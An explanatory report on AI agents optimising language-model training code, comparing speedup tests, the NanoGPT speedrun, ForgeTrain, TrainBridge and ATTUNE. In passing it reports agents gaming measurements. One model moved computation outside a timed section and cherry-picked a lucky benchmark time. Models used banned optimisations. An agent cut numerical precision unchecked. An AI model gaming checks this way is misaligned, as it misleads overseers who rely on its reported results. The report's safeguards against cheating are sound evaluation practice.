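Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives every new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small language model, and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 in May 2025 to about 52 in April 2026. The figures below come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models:

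| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9 |
| Skilled human, 4–8 hours | – | 4 |

The rise is good evidence that the models have improved at this kind of work, because the task stayed the same. The comparison with people is weaker, since the human figure covers at most a day's work and an expert with a week might do much better.

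A related test, in which the model optimises a single kernel, suggests that human gains flatten out, though. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 1 hour for a 4-fold speedup, 8 hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold, so the last 32 hours would make the kernel only 1.5 times faster. Mythos Preview's best run reached a 399-fold speedup.

Some attempts produced false speedups. In the training test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation into that function, so the timed section only looked up the answer. Anthropic excluded such trials and had people check the top scores.

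Some versions of the kernel test banned certain optimisations, but Anthropic found that recent models often used them anyway, partly because the test software kept prompting them to look for more speed. The grader accepted the results, and Anthropic no longer considers those versions reliable. A training team could have the same problem if it told an agent not to change the numerical precision but didn't check whether it had.

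### Why a production run can't become 52 times faster

A run with an MFU of 40%, similar to Llama 3's, can become at most 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as fast at the same precision. A 52-fold speedup would require an MFU of 2,080%.

Even a limit of 2.5 is optimistic. If the chips' clocks slow to 74% of their nominal speed under load, as Pedersen and colleagues measured on an H100, the limit falls to 0.74/0.40 = 1.85. Moving all the arithmetic to a 4-bit format with four times the peak throughput would raise the nominal limit to 10, still far below 52, and would probably make the trained model worse.

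By the same reasoning, Anthropic's starting code used at most 1/52, or 1.9%, of its processor's peak, because it could be made 52 times faster. This assumes that the amount of arithmetic and the precision stayed the same. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 describes the task as optimising a small training implementation that runs only on a CPU. Speedups of this size are common on CPUs. In Schardl's matrix-multiplication example, compiled C code running on one core reached 0.3% of peak, and using all the cores, the caches and the vector instructions made it 140 times faster.

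Anthropic's starting code may have had similar faults, but this is a guess. The task descriptions in the cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 don't specify the processor, the model size or the correctness checks. Anthropic says the speedup depends heavily on the starting code and warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

A CPU-only script also has no GPU kernels, no traffic between GPUs and no failed machines to replace. These account for much of the efficiency lost in a large run, so a high score on the script doesn't show that a model could recover it.

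Small gains are also harder to verify. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to optimise some code, and the model ended by running about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58, a false gain of 1.4%. That error hardly matters in a 52-fold speedup, but it is larger than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training and almost half of AVO's average gain over FlashAttention-4. An agent working on a mature training stack therefore needs much stricter timing rules than one working on a slow script.

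### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a better starting point. The task, described in the contest's code repository, Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, is to use eight H100s to train a neural network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Validation loss is the prediction error on text held back from training. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes on this hardware.

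According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut the speedrun record to 3 minutes by January 2025. It stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds that autumn, for a total speedup of 19x.

The contest permits changes to the model and the optimiser, so only part of this factor comes from running the same computation faster. The baseline's MFU gives an upper limit on that part. The contest's FineWeb sample has 10 billion tokens, and the estimate below assumes that the baseline passed through it once. GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, and it trains on sequences of 1,024 tokens:

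FLOPs per token = 6 × 124 million + 12 × 12 × 768 × 1,024 ≈ 0.86 billion

MFU = (10 billion × 0.86 billion) / (8 × 989 trillion × 2,700 seconds) ≈ 40%

Karpathy's code was therefore already about as efficient as a good production run. At the same precision, faster execution could have sped up training by a factor of at most 2.5, so the remaining factor of at least 7.7 would have come from changes that let the model reach the target with less arithmetic. The record code also computes the model's output layer in 8 bits, which raises the 2.5 limit somewhat and lowers the 7.7 limit.

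The techniques behind the 3-minute record support the same conclusion. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists twelve of them. Nine change the model or how it learns, including a new optimiser called Muon, extra connections between layers and attention that covers only nearby tokens. One is the 8-bit output layer. Only two mainly make execution more efficient: a better way to combine gradients across GPUs, and FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates fast kernels for unusual attention patterns.

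Most of the 19-fold speedup is therefore algorithmic progress. It still matters for estimating what engineering can recover, because many skilled people worked on code that began at 40% MFU and found most of their gains by changing the computation.

### Agents on the speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that agents using the models of the time struggled to reproduce the contestants' improvements, even with detailed hints. It turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent received the script of one record, with or without hints about the next improvement, and had to reproduce the next record.

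By May 2026, coding agents were setting records in at least one branch of the contest. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) worked on the optimiser track for about two weeks. Contestants on this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. They must keep the model and data fixed, and may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and initial parameters.

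The best human entry needed 2,990 steps. Claude Code cut this by 2% to 2,930, and Codex reached 2,950. Repeated runs had to confirm each result, because a lucky random seed could otherwise look like progress.

The agents were good at testing settings and combining known methods, but in one session, when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Both final entries used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude Code found it only after a restart, when it rechecked the contest's recent submissions.

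The agents also tended to add components without testing whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove components and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human entry.

People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing but sometimes to correct a broken rule or restart a stalled search. In the first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept treating the task as finished, despite instructions to continue. Codex rarely stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

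The search took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. Saving 2% of an average run saves about 0.03 GPU-hours, so the search would recover the compute it used only after roughly half a million runs at this scale. It makes financial sense only if the improvements carry over to much larger models, and Prime Intellect reports no test of that. The track also doesn't count running time, so an optimiser that needs fewer steps but does more work in each one could win and still train the model more slowly.

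### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch project (2026) uses a simpler setup. As Jaber and Jaber describe it, an agent edits a 630-line training script, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. In two days on a single GPU, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy reported that the changes also worked on a larger model and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

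The 11% gain includes improvements other than faster code. The agent's score was the validation loss after five minutes of training. Faster code improves this score because the model sees more text in that time, but a better learning rate or architecture improves it too. The gain from faster code alone must therefore have been smaller than 11%, unless some of the other changes slowed the code down.

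Short runs can also favour changes that help only at the start of training. The result on the larger model makes this less of a worry, but that model was still tiny compared with Llama 3 or Gemini.

### Where cheap tuning helps

The compute needed to find a gain seems to rise steeply as code matures. The autoresearch agent used about 48 GPU-hours to find its 11%, while Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000, almost 300 times as many, to find 2% in a contest that experts had already worked on. The comparison is rough because one percentage measures time and the other measures steps.

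Agents are therefore most useful on code that nobody has had time to tune. Research groups write many scripts for short experiments, and it is often not worth a day of an engineer's time to make one four times faster. Anthropic's test suggests that an agent can now achieve a much larger speedup on similar code. The savings per script may be small, but they can add up across many scripts.

Agents can also diagnose faults faster. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little background. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days that Anthropic says such work normally takes. This is a single example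 that Anthropic chose itself, but it comes from a production cluster, where faster diagnosis can raise goodput even if every kernel is already close to its performance limit.

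## ForgeTrain: a training framework rewritten for one model

The training scripts in the speed-up tests are small enough for an agent to rewrite completely. In September 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest tried this with a much larger program, the framework that runs a distributed training job. Their system, described in *ForgeTrain*, has an agent write a new framework for each combination of model and chip. The new frameworks raised MFU by 4.7 to 33.2% over the ones they replaced, with larger gains where the existing software was less mature.

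### What a general framework costs

A general framework such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM must support many models, cluster sizes and chips. The main directory of version 0.15 contains 128,275 lines of code, and about one line in 134 is a branch that depends on the user's configuration. One of the matrix multiplications in attention passes through seven layers of Python code before it reaches its kernel. The ForgeTrain team calls the resulting loss of efficiency a "generality tax". Part of it is the time the extra code takes to run, which matters only if the GPU has to wait for the host. The rest comes from design choices that have to work for every user, so they may not be the best for any particular one.

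The team's main example of a bad compromise involves the environment variable CUDA_DEVICE_MAX_CONNECTIONS, which sets how many hardware queues the host can use to send work to the GPU. Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism both overlap communication with computation, but they need different values. In tensor parallelism, the communication kernel has to start before the multiplication it overlaps with, and a single queue guarantees that order. NVIDIA's *Performance Tuning Guide* therefore gives 1 as the setting for the H100. In expert parallelism, the GPU exchanges some tokens while it computes on others, and the two jobs need separate queues. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts*, part of Megatron's documentation, lists a value above 1 as a requirement.

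A mixture-of-experts model that also uses tensor parallelism needs both settings, but the variable can have only one value. Megatron-LM warns users to choose 1 or 32 depending on which kind of parallelism matters more. A framework for one model could keep several queues and specify which operations must wait for which others, so both overlaps would work.

The conflict probably hurts performance less than it first appears to. NVIDIA's *MoE Expert-Parallel Overlap Skill* reports a test in which overlapping the expert communication cut the training step from 41.25 to 31.31 seconds. LoongForge's *MoE All-to-All Overlap*, from the manual of another framework, recommends a value of 32 and warns only of a slight loss in the tensor-parallel overlap. Many users could therefore choose 32 and keep most of the benefit. The ForgeTrain experiments can't confirm this, because none of the models used both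 tensor and expert parallelism.

### From an exact copy to a faster version

ForgeTrain's agent starts with an empty repository and a reference, which is an existing framework whose results the team trusts. The agent can keep some of the software below the framework, and the new H100 frameworks still use PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries.

The agent first runs the reference on the chosen model and records its intermediate results, including activations, gradients and the optimiser's state. For MiniCPM4 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, the new framework had to match 522 recorded arrays bit for bit. The training loss alone would be easier to compare, but errors can cancel out in it, and some take thousands of steps to affect it. An exact comparison also points the agent to the operation that went wrong. A framework that passed this test on eight GPUs ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's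 speed.

After that, the requirement changes from identical numbers to equal training quality, meaning that the loss curve must match the reference to within normal variation between runs. This lets the agent fuse operations, add numbers in a different order and write new kernels, all of which change the rounding.

The work proceeds through milestones, such as matching a single operation, implementing tensor parallelism or reaching a given speed. At each speed milestone, a script trains the model and measures quality and throughput. The system adds changes that pass to the new baseline and discards the rest. The agent writes the test scripts before it starts building and can't edit them afterwards. A second agent checks for cheating, such as invented measurements or an altered workload.

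An agent that accepts only improvements could get stuck, because some optimisations make the program slower before they make it faster. ForgeTrain therefore gives the agent notes on which kinds of change have been worth a temporary slowdown. For example, the first version of the kernel for attention's backward pass took 5.19 milliseconds. Reorganising its threads and memory buffers raised the time to between 6.3 and 6.9 milliseconds, but made possible a new data layout that cut it to 2.22. Three smaller changes then brought it to 1.90.

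### Gains on seven models

The references were Megatron-LM on the H100, and MindSpeed (Huawei's training library) and PyTorch on Huawei's Ascend 910. The gains below are relative increases in MFU:

| Model | Chips | Reference MFU | New MFU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | 2 H100 | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 8 H100 | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% |
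| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 H100 | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM5 16B (MoE) | 8 H100 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5 130M | 2 Ascend 910 | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |

The agent improved dense models on the H100 the least, by only 2 to 4 percentage points. NVIDIA's engineers had already tuned that combination for years. Even this baseline, version 0.15, was slightly out of date, since NVIDIA's documentation dates it to November 2025, ten months before the ForgeTrain results.

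The mixture-of-experts baseline looks weaker. In *PithTrain* (2026), Megatron-LM reached 42.3% MFU on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another small mixture-of-experts model, using eight H200s, which have the same peak computing speed as H100s. Part of the difference may come from the models. The hidden layers in MiniCPM5's experts are only 512 wide, so the formula from *MegaScale-MoE* gives a ratio of computing time to communication time of 1.5 × 512 × 450 billion / 989 trillion = 0.35 on the H100. At that ratio, communication is hard to hide behind computation. Still, a better configuration of Megatron-LM might have achieved some of the 17.7% gain without any new code.

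A compact framework can beat Megatron-LM on several models without being rewritten for each one. *PithTrain* describes such a framework, with about 11,000 lines of code compared with 149,000 for the whole of Megatron-LM. In five tests on mixture-of-experts models, its throughput ranged from 5% below Megatron-LM's to 49% above it. Agents wrote some of its kernels, and its schedule for overlapping communication builds on DeepSeek's.

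The Ascend baselines are harder to judge. The MindSpeed version was built on a Megatron release from May 2025, and the reference for the 130-million-parameter model was ordinary PyTorch, which had probably received much less tuning for this job. The ForgeTrain team also says it has not verified that MindSpeed counts FLOPs the same way. If it doesn't, the 15.5% could be too high or too low.

### Ports to a less mature chip

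Gains on Ascend chips can be much larger when the baseline is a fresh port. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ported 27 of the NanoGPT speedrun's record programs from eight H100s to eight Ascend 910Cs. Agents then made them 1.95 times as fast on average, with the same training schedule and the same loss target at the same step. Four other training jobs, including some for image and vision-language models, became about 1.7 times as fast.

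The first port was slow, taking 563 seconds, because the Ascend compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program. On the H100, PyTorch's compiler cut the training time of one record from 338 seconds to 128.

TrainBridge takes hints from the mature GPU compiler. Its agent compares the H100 program before and after compilation to see which operations the compiler removed or fused, then looks for the same waste in the Ascend program. In one case, the program shifted some attention keys by one token in a way that caused a series of slow copies. The agent rewrote this operation and cut its time from 2.60 to 0.51 milliseconds. It then used measurements on the Ascend chips to look for problems that the GPU comparison could not reveal.

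Over three 12-hour attempts on the same record, a general coding agent averaged 419 seconds, compared with 283 for TrainBridge. An agent that had measurements from the Ascend chip but no compiler hints reached about 334 seconds in a single attempt. Much of the gain therefore came from the hints, which transfer optimisations that human compiler engineers had already worked out for another chip.

The speedrun programs took 4.0 times as long on the Ascend 910C chips as on the H100s before the agents tuned them, and 2.0 times as long afterwards. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput, which alone would explain a ratio of 1.3. The tuned programs therefore still took about 1.5 times as long as the difference in peak throughput would predict, though differences in memory and communication may explain some of that gap.

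### Time in a step and the value of new kernels

On the H100, the ForgeTrain agent had fewer obvious faults to fix. It measured where the GPU's computing time went in MiniCPM4 0.5B, leaving out communication. The last column gives each group's share of the model's arithmetic:

| Operations | Share of time | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (GEMM) | 55.9% | 81.2% |
| Attention | 16.6% | 18.8% |
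| Elementwise (normalisation, activations, optimiser and similar) | 24.4% | almost none |
| Other | 3.1% | almost none |

Elementwise operations took a quarter of the time, so the agent could gain from fusing them. This share is usually smaller in large models. According to NVIDIA's guide, the work in matrix multiplication grows with the square of the model's width, while most elementwise work grows only in proportion to the width. Making the model four times as wide would therefore roughly quadruple the ratio of matrix multiplication to elementwise work. The optimiser is an exception because its elementwise work grows with the number of parameters. Fusion gains on a half-billion-parameter model may therefore not carry over to one with hundreds of billions.

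The agent first improved the framework without writing new matrix-multiplication or attention kernels. This raised MFU on 16 H100s from 30.45% to 41.66%, compared with 40.3% for Megatron-LM. Most of this work reproduced standard techniques, such as sharding the optimiser and sending gradients during the backward pass. The framework overtook Megatron-LM only at the 23rd of 30 recorded steps, when a fused kernel for encoding token positions added 1.7 points.

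Some changes that looked valuable in the code had no visible effect. Megatron-LM makes three passes over the parameters to limit the size of the gradients, update the weights and copy them to 16-bit form. The agent combined these passes into one kernel, but the measured MFU stayed at 35.24%.

The agent then wrote kernels for the exact matrix sizes in the model. Its matrix multiplications were about as fast as NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. They were faster in five of ten comparisons and slower in the other five, with differences from −7% to +5%. The attention results were more uneven:

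| Share of peak | New kernel | cuDNN | FlashAttention-3 | FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 42.6% | 47.8% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Backward pass | 45.7% | 35.0% | 43.4% | 43.3% |

The new backward pass was about 5% faster than both FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. FlashAttention-3 is the more relevant comparison because it was written for the H100. When timed separately, the new pass's kernels took slightly longer in total than FlashAttention-4's (2.07 milliseconds against 1.99). The pass was still faster overall because the agent let each kernel start before the previous one had finished.

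With the new kernels, the framework's MFU rose from 41.66% to 44.13%, which means each step took 5.6% less time. About half of the saving came from the faster attention backward pass. Based on the speeds in the table, cuDNN's backward pass took nearly three quarters of the attention time, or 12% of the GPU's computing time, so a kernel 1.31 times as fast saves about 3%. The rest probably came from matrix multiplication. The agent fused some of the gradient calculations and used ordinary autotuning, timing several kernels for each matrix size and picking the fastest.

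### Whether the models learn equally well

The team compared longer training runs on three models, but with slower frameworks than the ones that produced the largest gains. The MiniCPM4 0.5B run, for example, used a framework written by an older agent and did not use the new matrix-multiplication and attention kernels. Two of the runs cover only the "decay" phase near the end of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. The third covers pretraining and fine-tuning.

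| Model | Chips | Gain in MFU | Average score, new | Average score, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | 16 H100 | 3.4% | 53.84 | 53.16 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 32 Ascend 910 | 10.1% | 38.22 | 38.90 |
| MiniCPM5 130M | 2 Ascend 910 | 8.3% | 23.88 | 22.95 |

The average benchmark scores differ by less than one point and in both directions, so there is no sign of consistent damage. Individual scores changed more. The 1-billion-parameter model lost 4.3 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and 4.7 on a reasoning benchmark, but gained 3.5 on a programming one. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 points, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

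The 1-billion-parameter model's two runs ended with losses of 1.3227 and 1.3226, which is reassuring. The smallest model's losses were 0.845 and 0.861, a difference of 1.9%, nearly as large as the one Hu found between 4-bit and 16-bit training. The new framework did better on four of the five benchmarks, so it probably did no harm. But without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the difference in loss is within normal variation.

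### Why the agent needed a reference and a quality test

The team ran two further experiments with parts of the system removed. In the first, an agent worked on the 16-billion-parameter model without any of ForgeTrain's milestones or tests. It sped up training by lowering the optimiser's precision from 32 to 16 bits. Megatron-LM offers a similar option, storing part of the optimiser's state in 16 bits. But the agent had changed the calculation without showing that the model still learned equally well, so the team could not count the result as an efficiency gain.

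In the second experiment, an agent working on MiniCPM4 0.5B kept the milestones but had no standard for training quality. It made the opposite mistake, still requiring exact agreement and rejecting changes to attention and to the order of additions because they would alter the rounding. After 33 rounds its MFU was still about 37%, compared with 46.1% for the complete system. Each experiment was a single run, so another attempt might have gone differently, but both failures occurred because the agent could not tell which numerical changes were acceptable.

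An earlier NVIDIA project shows another way that correct parts can make a slow system. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for much of PyTorch that agents wrote in about two months. People set the goals but did not review individual changes. The software trained three small models successfully but took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as PyTorch.

Xu and colleagues attribute its main problem to a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work well separately perform badly together, rather than to the individual kernels. One attention kernel was 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in a typical training configuration, although it was slower in another test. But the agents also added a lock that allowed only one backward pass at a time, which prevented certain errors but could leave fast kernels waiting for work. Tests of single operations missed some correctness problems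 too. In one case, training went wrong after many steps because the code reused memory that it had not cleared.

The ForgeTrain team attributes VibeTensor's slowness to the lack of a reference for how the whole system should behave. That is plausible, but comparing the two projects doesn't prove it. VibeTensor's agents did check some operations against PyTorch, and they had a harder task because they had to replace PyTorch, while ForgeTrain's agent could build on it. VibeTensor was also not meant to match PyTorch's speed.

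### Larger runs and many frameworks

ForgeTrain's largest model has 16 billion parameters, and its tests used between 2 and 32 chips. None of the tests used pipeline parallelism or involved the frequent failures of a run like Llama 3's. The results therefore only weakly support the team's estimate that a 10% improvement across the industry would be worth $70 billion a year.

The compute used to write a framework is also easier to recover on a large run. For MiniCPM4 0.5B, the agent overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached 41.66% MFU two to three days later. If it occupied all 16 H100s for three days, it used about 1,150 GPU-hours. The new framework takes 3.3% less time than Megatron-LM, so it would recover those GPU-hours on a job that takes Megatron-LM about 35,000 GPU-hours, or three months on the same 16 GPUs. This excludes the cost of the language model. A frontier run would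 recover the 1,150 GPU-hours within hours, but nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

Maintenance is the other unanswered question. A team with one framework per model would have to repeat every bug fix and new feature in each framework. *PithTrain* offers some evidence that agents can work more efficiently on small codebases. When Claude Opus 4.7 added new model features, it needed up to 62% fewer steps and up to 44% less GPU time in PithTrain than in Megatron-LM. But the benchmark did not test making the same change across many models, where a shared framework has the advantage.

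## ATTUNE: agents that tune the settings of a training job

ForgeTrain's agent rewrote the framework, but an agent can also search for better settings without changing the code. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Amazon. On average, training jobs ran 1.7 times as fast with its settings as with recipes tuned by Amazon's own experts. On public recipes, its gains ranged from zero to 164%.

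### Why a recipe is hard to choose

A recipe sets how a job splits the model across GPUs, how much of the batch a GPU processes at once (the microbatch), which intermediate results the job recomputes, which kernels it runs and how it overlaps communication with computation. Most of these choices, including recomputation, trade memory against time. Avoiding tensor parallelism saves communication, but each GPU then stores more of a layer's intermediate results. Offloading, which keeps the optimiser state in host memory, frees GPU memory but can make the GPU wait.

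*Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker AMD, counts about 160 ways to lay out Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 64 GPUs. Eight microbatch sizes, three levels of recomputation, two communication methods and five pipeline schedules bring the total to about 38,000 combinations. Fan and colleagues used about 25 GPU-hours for each short test of the same model on 128 GPUs. At that rate, testing every combination would take almost a million GPU-hours.

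Many combinations of settings would not run. One Mixtral layout without recomputation needs 277 gigabytes per GPU, including 198 for intermediate results, while a B200 has 180. Raina and colleagues note that a recipe that seemed to fit can run out of memory if the stored data is miscounted by four bytes per element. A small change to a fast recipe can therefore crash the job, which is a problem for search methods that rely on similar settings performing similarly.

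### Planners and black-box search

The first tools to automate this choice were planners, which estimate the speed of a parallel layout instead of running it. FlexFlow (2019) searched layouts at random. *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) covered more kinds of parallelism by dividing the problem into two levels.

At the lower level, Alpa chooses how to divide each operation in one section of the model among a group of GPUs, preferably with fast links between them. The GPUs can split a matrix multiplication by the rows of the first matrix, by the columns of the second, or along the dimension that the two share, in which case they have to add up their partial results. Each choice produces its output in a particular layout, and converting it for the next operation may take more communication. Alpa uses integer linear programming, a standard method for problems with many yes-or-no decisions,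 to find the set of choices with the lowest estimated running time.

At the upper level, Alpa divides the model into pipeline stages and the cluster into groups of GPUs. It uses the lower level to estimate how long each stage would take to run on each group, then uses dynamic programming to build a full plan from the best plans for smaller parts. This plan may not be the best possible one, because Alpa optimises the two levels separately.

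Alpa's gains depended on the baseline. On GPT models, it only matched the speed of Megatron-LM, whose developers had designed their layout for such models. On mixture-of-experts models, it was 3.5 times as fast as the DeepSpeed framework on two servers and 9.7 times as fast on four.

Planners rely on cost estimates that can be wrong, and they mostly leave out settings other than the layout. Black-box search avoids the first problem by running the job with different settings and measuring its speed. It can pick the settings at random or use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results to choose the next test. Neither method uses information about why a run was slow or crashed, so both can waste many runs.

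### How ATTUNE searches

ATTUNE gives a general coding agent, Claude Code, a working recipe and a budget in GPU-hours. The agent also receives a "skill", which consists of search rules, scripts and a catalogue of what each setting did in earlier tuning campaigns. It then repeats a loop:

1. It uses the logs, and a detailed profile if necessary, to find what limits the fastest recipe so far.
2. It proposes a change and states how much it should help, and why.
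3. It changes one setting, or one group of parallelism settings that depend on each other, and launches a short run.
4. Scripts outside the agent's control measure the speed and decide whether the new recipe takes the lead.

The agent can read the framework's source code and change any setting it finds there, but it doesn't edit the code.

A new recipe must normally be more than 3% faster to replace the current best, because identical runs vary in speed. The standard deviation was 0.5 to 1.3% on the four models for which Fan and colleagues measured it. If the agent tested 20 equally fast recipes once each, with a standard deviation of 1%, the luckiest would typically appear almost 2% faster than average. The 3% rule prevents such false gains, but it also keeps ATTUNE from reliably detecting a real gain of 1%, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Gemini.

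Two checks guard against changes that alter what the model learns. Before each launch, a script checks the job's settings against a list of 182 settings that change training. One is a capacity limit for experts, which saves time by dropping tokens when too many go to the same expert. Another looks like a communication setting but also stops the framework from adding up gradients in 32 bits. After the run, a second script compares the loss at the first training step with the original recipe's and rejects a difference of more than 5%. This second check is much looser than ForgeTrain's array-by-array comparison, but ATTUNE also changes much less.

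### Tuning GLM-4.5

GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Fan and colleagues tuned it on 128 B200s, starting from a public NVIDIA recipe for the H100. That recipe split matrices two ways, divided the layers into eight pipeline stages and spread the experts over 16 GPUs. Each server has eight GPUs, so the expert traffic had to cross between servers. The job processed 728 tokens per second on each GPU.

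In the most successful of three campaigns, the agent made these launches:

| Launch | Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 stages, experts over 8 GPUs | 708 |
| 2 | No tensor parallelism, 8 stages | out of memory |
| 3 | No tensor parallelism, 16 stages, experts over 8 GPUs | out of memory |
| 4 | Launch 3 with full recomputation | 1,073 |
| 5 | Launch 4 with 8 stages, experts over 16 GPUs | about 668 |
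| 6 | Launch 4 with layers divided differently | about 1,083 |
| 7 | Launch 4 with another library for expert traffic | about 1,022 |
| 8 | Launch 4 with interleaved pipeline stages | 1,090 |
| 9 | Launch 4 with each sequence split over two GPUs | about 602 |

(The approximate speeds are the agent's estimates for runs that it stopped early.)

The first change kept expert traffic inside each server but didn't make the job faster. The agent concluded from the low rate of arithmetic that the GPUs were mostly waiting for communication and for kernels to start. It tried removing tensor parallelism to eliminate some of that communication, but the job ran out of memory twice. The agent then turned on full recomputation, reasoning that the extra arithmetic would add little time because the GPUs were often idle. The new recipe was 47% faster than the original.

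Launch 5 showed that the agent had wrongly concluded from launch 1 that the placement of experts didn't matter. Returning to the old placement and eight stages now made the job 38% slower. In the original recipe, other delays had hidden the time spent sending expert traffic between servers. A tuner that rejects a setting after one test can easily miss such an interaction.

ATTUNE selected launch 8 as the fastest valid recipe, although it was only 1.6% faster than launch 4, too little to count as a separate gain. In the final measurements, launch 8 reached 1,119 tokens per second, 54.7% more than the original. The other two campaigns gained only 22.4% and 24.7%, which brought the average gain to 33.9%. Neither tried the combination from launch 4, even though the skill included an instruction to retry with memory-saving settings after running out of memory.

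### Gains by starting point

The table below gives results on public recipes. The results for the last four models are averages of three campaigns, and the others come from one campaign each.

| Model | Starting recipe | GPUs | MFU before | MFU after | Throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | NVIDIA benchmark | 8 H100 | 33.4% | 35.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | NVIDIA benchmark | 8 H100 | 27.9% | 30.7% | 9.9% |
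| GPT-OSS-20B | NVIDIA benchmark | 8 H100 | 30.1% | 35.3% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NVIDIA benchmark | 64 H100 | 36.4% | 46.0% | 26.4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs | 64 B200 | 3.2% | 8.5% | 164.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | for the H100 | 128 B200 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | vendor benchmark, ported | 128 B200 | 22.2% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | vendor benchmark, ported | 128 H100 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0% |

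The gains on NVIDIA's benchmarks are the best evidence that ATTUNE can improve a mature baseline, because Fan and colleagues ran the recipes unchanged, in NVIDIA's software and on the chips they were written for. But they couldn't quite reproduce NVIDIA's published speeds, and the gains fall to 6 to 17% when compared with those speeds. On Llama 3.1 70B, the agent stopped splitting each sequence across GPUs and switched to FlashAttention-3. Computation then took 98.5% of the training step, so further layout changes could gain very little. Most of the other gains came from adjusting how the GPUs exchange tokens between experts. ATTUNE's developers had already used three of these four models to develop or test it, so it may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

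The very low MFUs of MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.5 come partly from recipes that suited other jobs. MiniMax-M2's recipe kept optimiser state in host memory, and all three campaigns gained speed by moving it back to the GPUs. GLM-4.5 processed only one sequence per microbatch, which produced many short kernels and left the GPUs idle between them. The B200's higher peak throughput also lowers MFU, as higher peaks did on earlier chips. Even after tuning, both models had much lower MFUs than Beam's 21%, and their large percentage gains mostly reflect poor starting points.

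Llama 3.1 405B's MFU looks low for another reason: it is calculated against the 8-bit peak. Against the 16-bit peak, ATTUNE raised it from 44% to 47%. But NVIDIA had published a speed of 661 tokens per second per GPU for this recipe, and it ran at only 395 after being ported to Amazon's software. ATTUNE raised that to 422, recovering about a tenth of the loss. It recovered none of a similar loss on Mixtral. Fan and colleagues attribute about 30% of the extra time per step to the new framework's own work between steps. An agent that can change only settings can't remove that work, but one that rewrites the framework might.

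The production gains, 1.7 times on average and 3.9 times at best, come from nine post-training jobs (training done after the main pretraining run) on three models, which ATTUNE's developers had also used to build the system. The 3.9-fold gain was for a model with 397 billion parameters on B200s. The agent stopped offloading to the host, interleaved the pipeline stages and halved the number of GPUs, and the job as a whole still ran about twice as fast. Amazon's experts had tuned the original recipes, but a gain this large suggests that at least this one was far from the best available.

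### Comparison with other tuners

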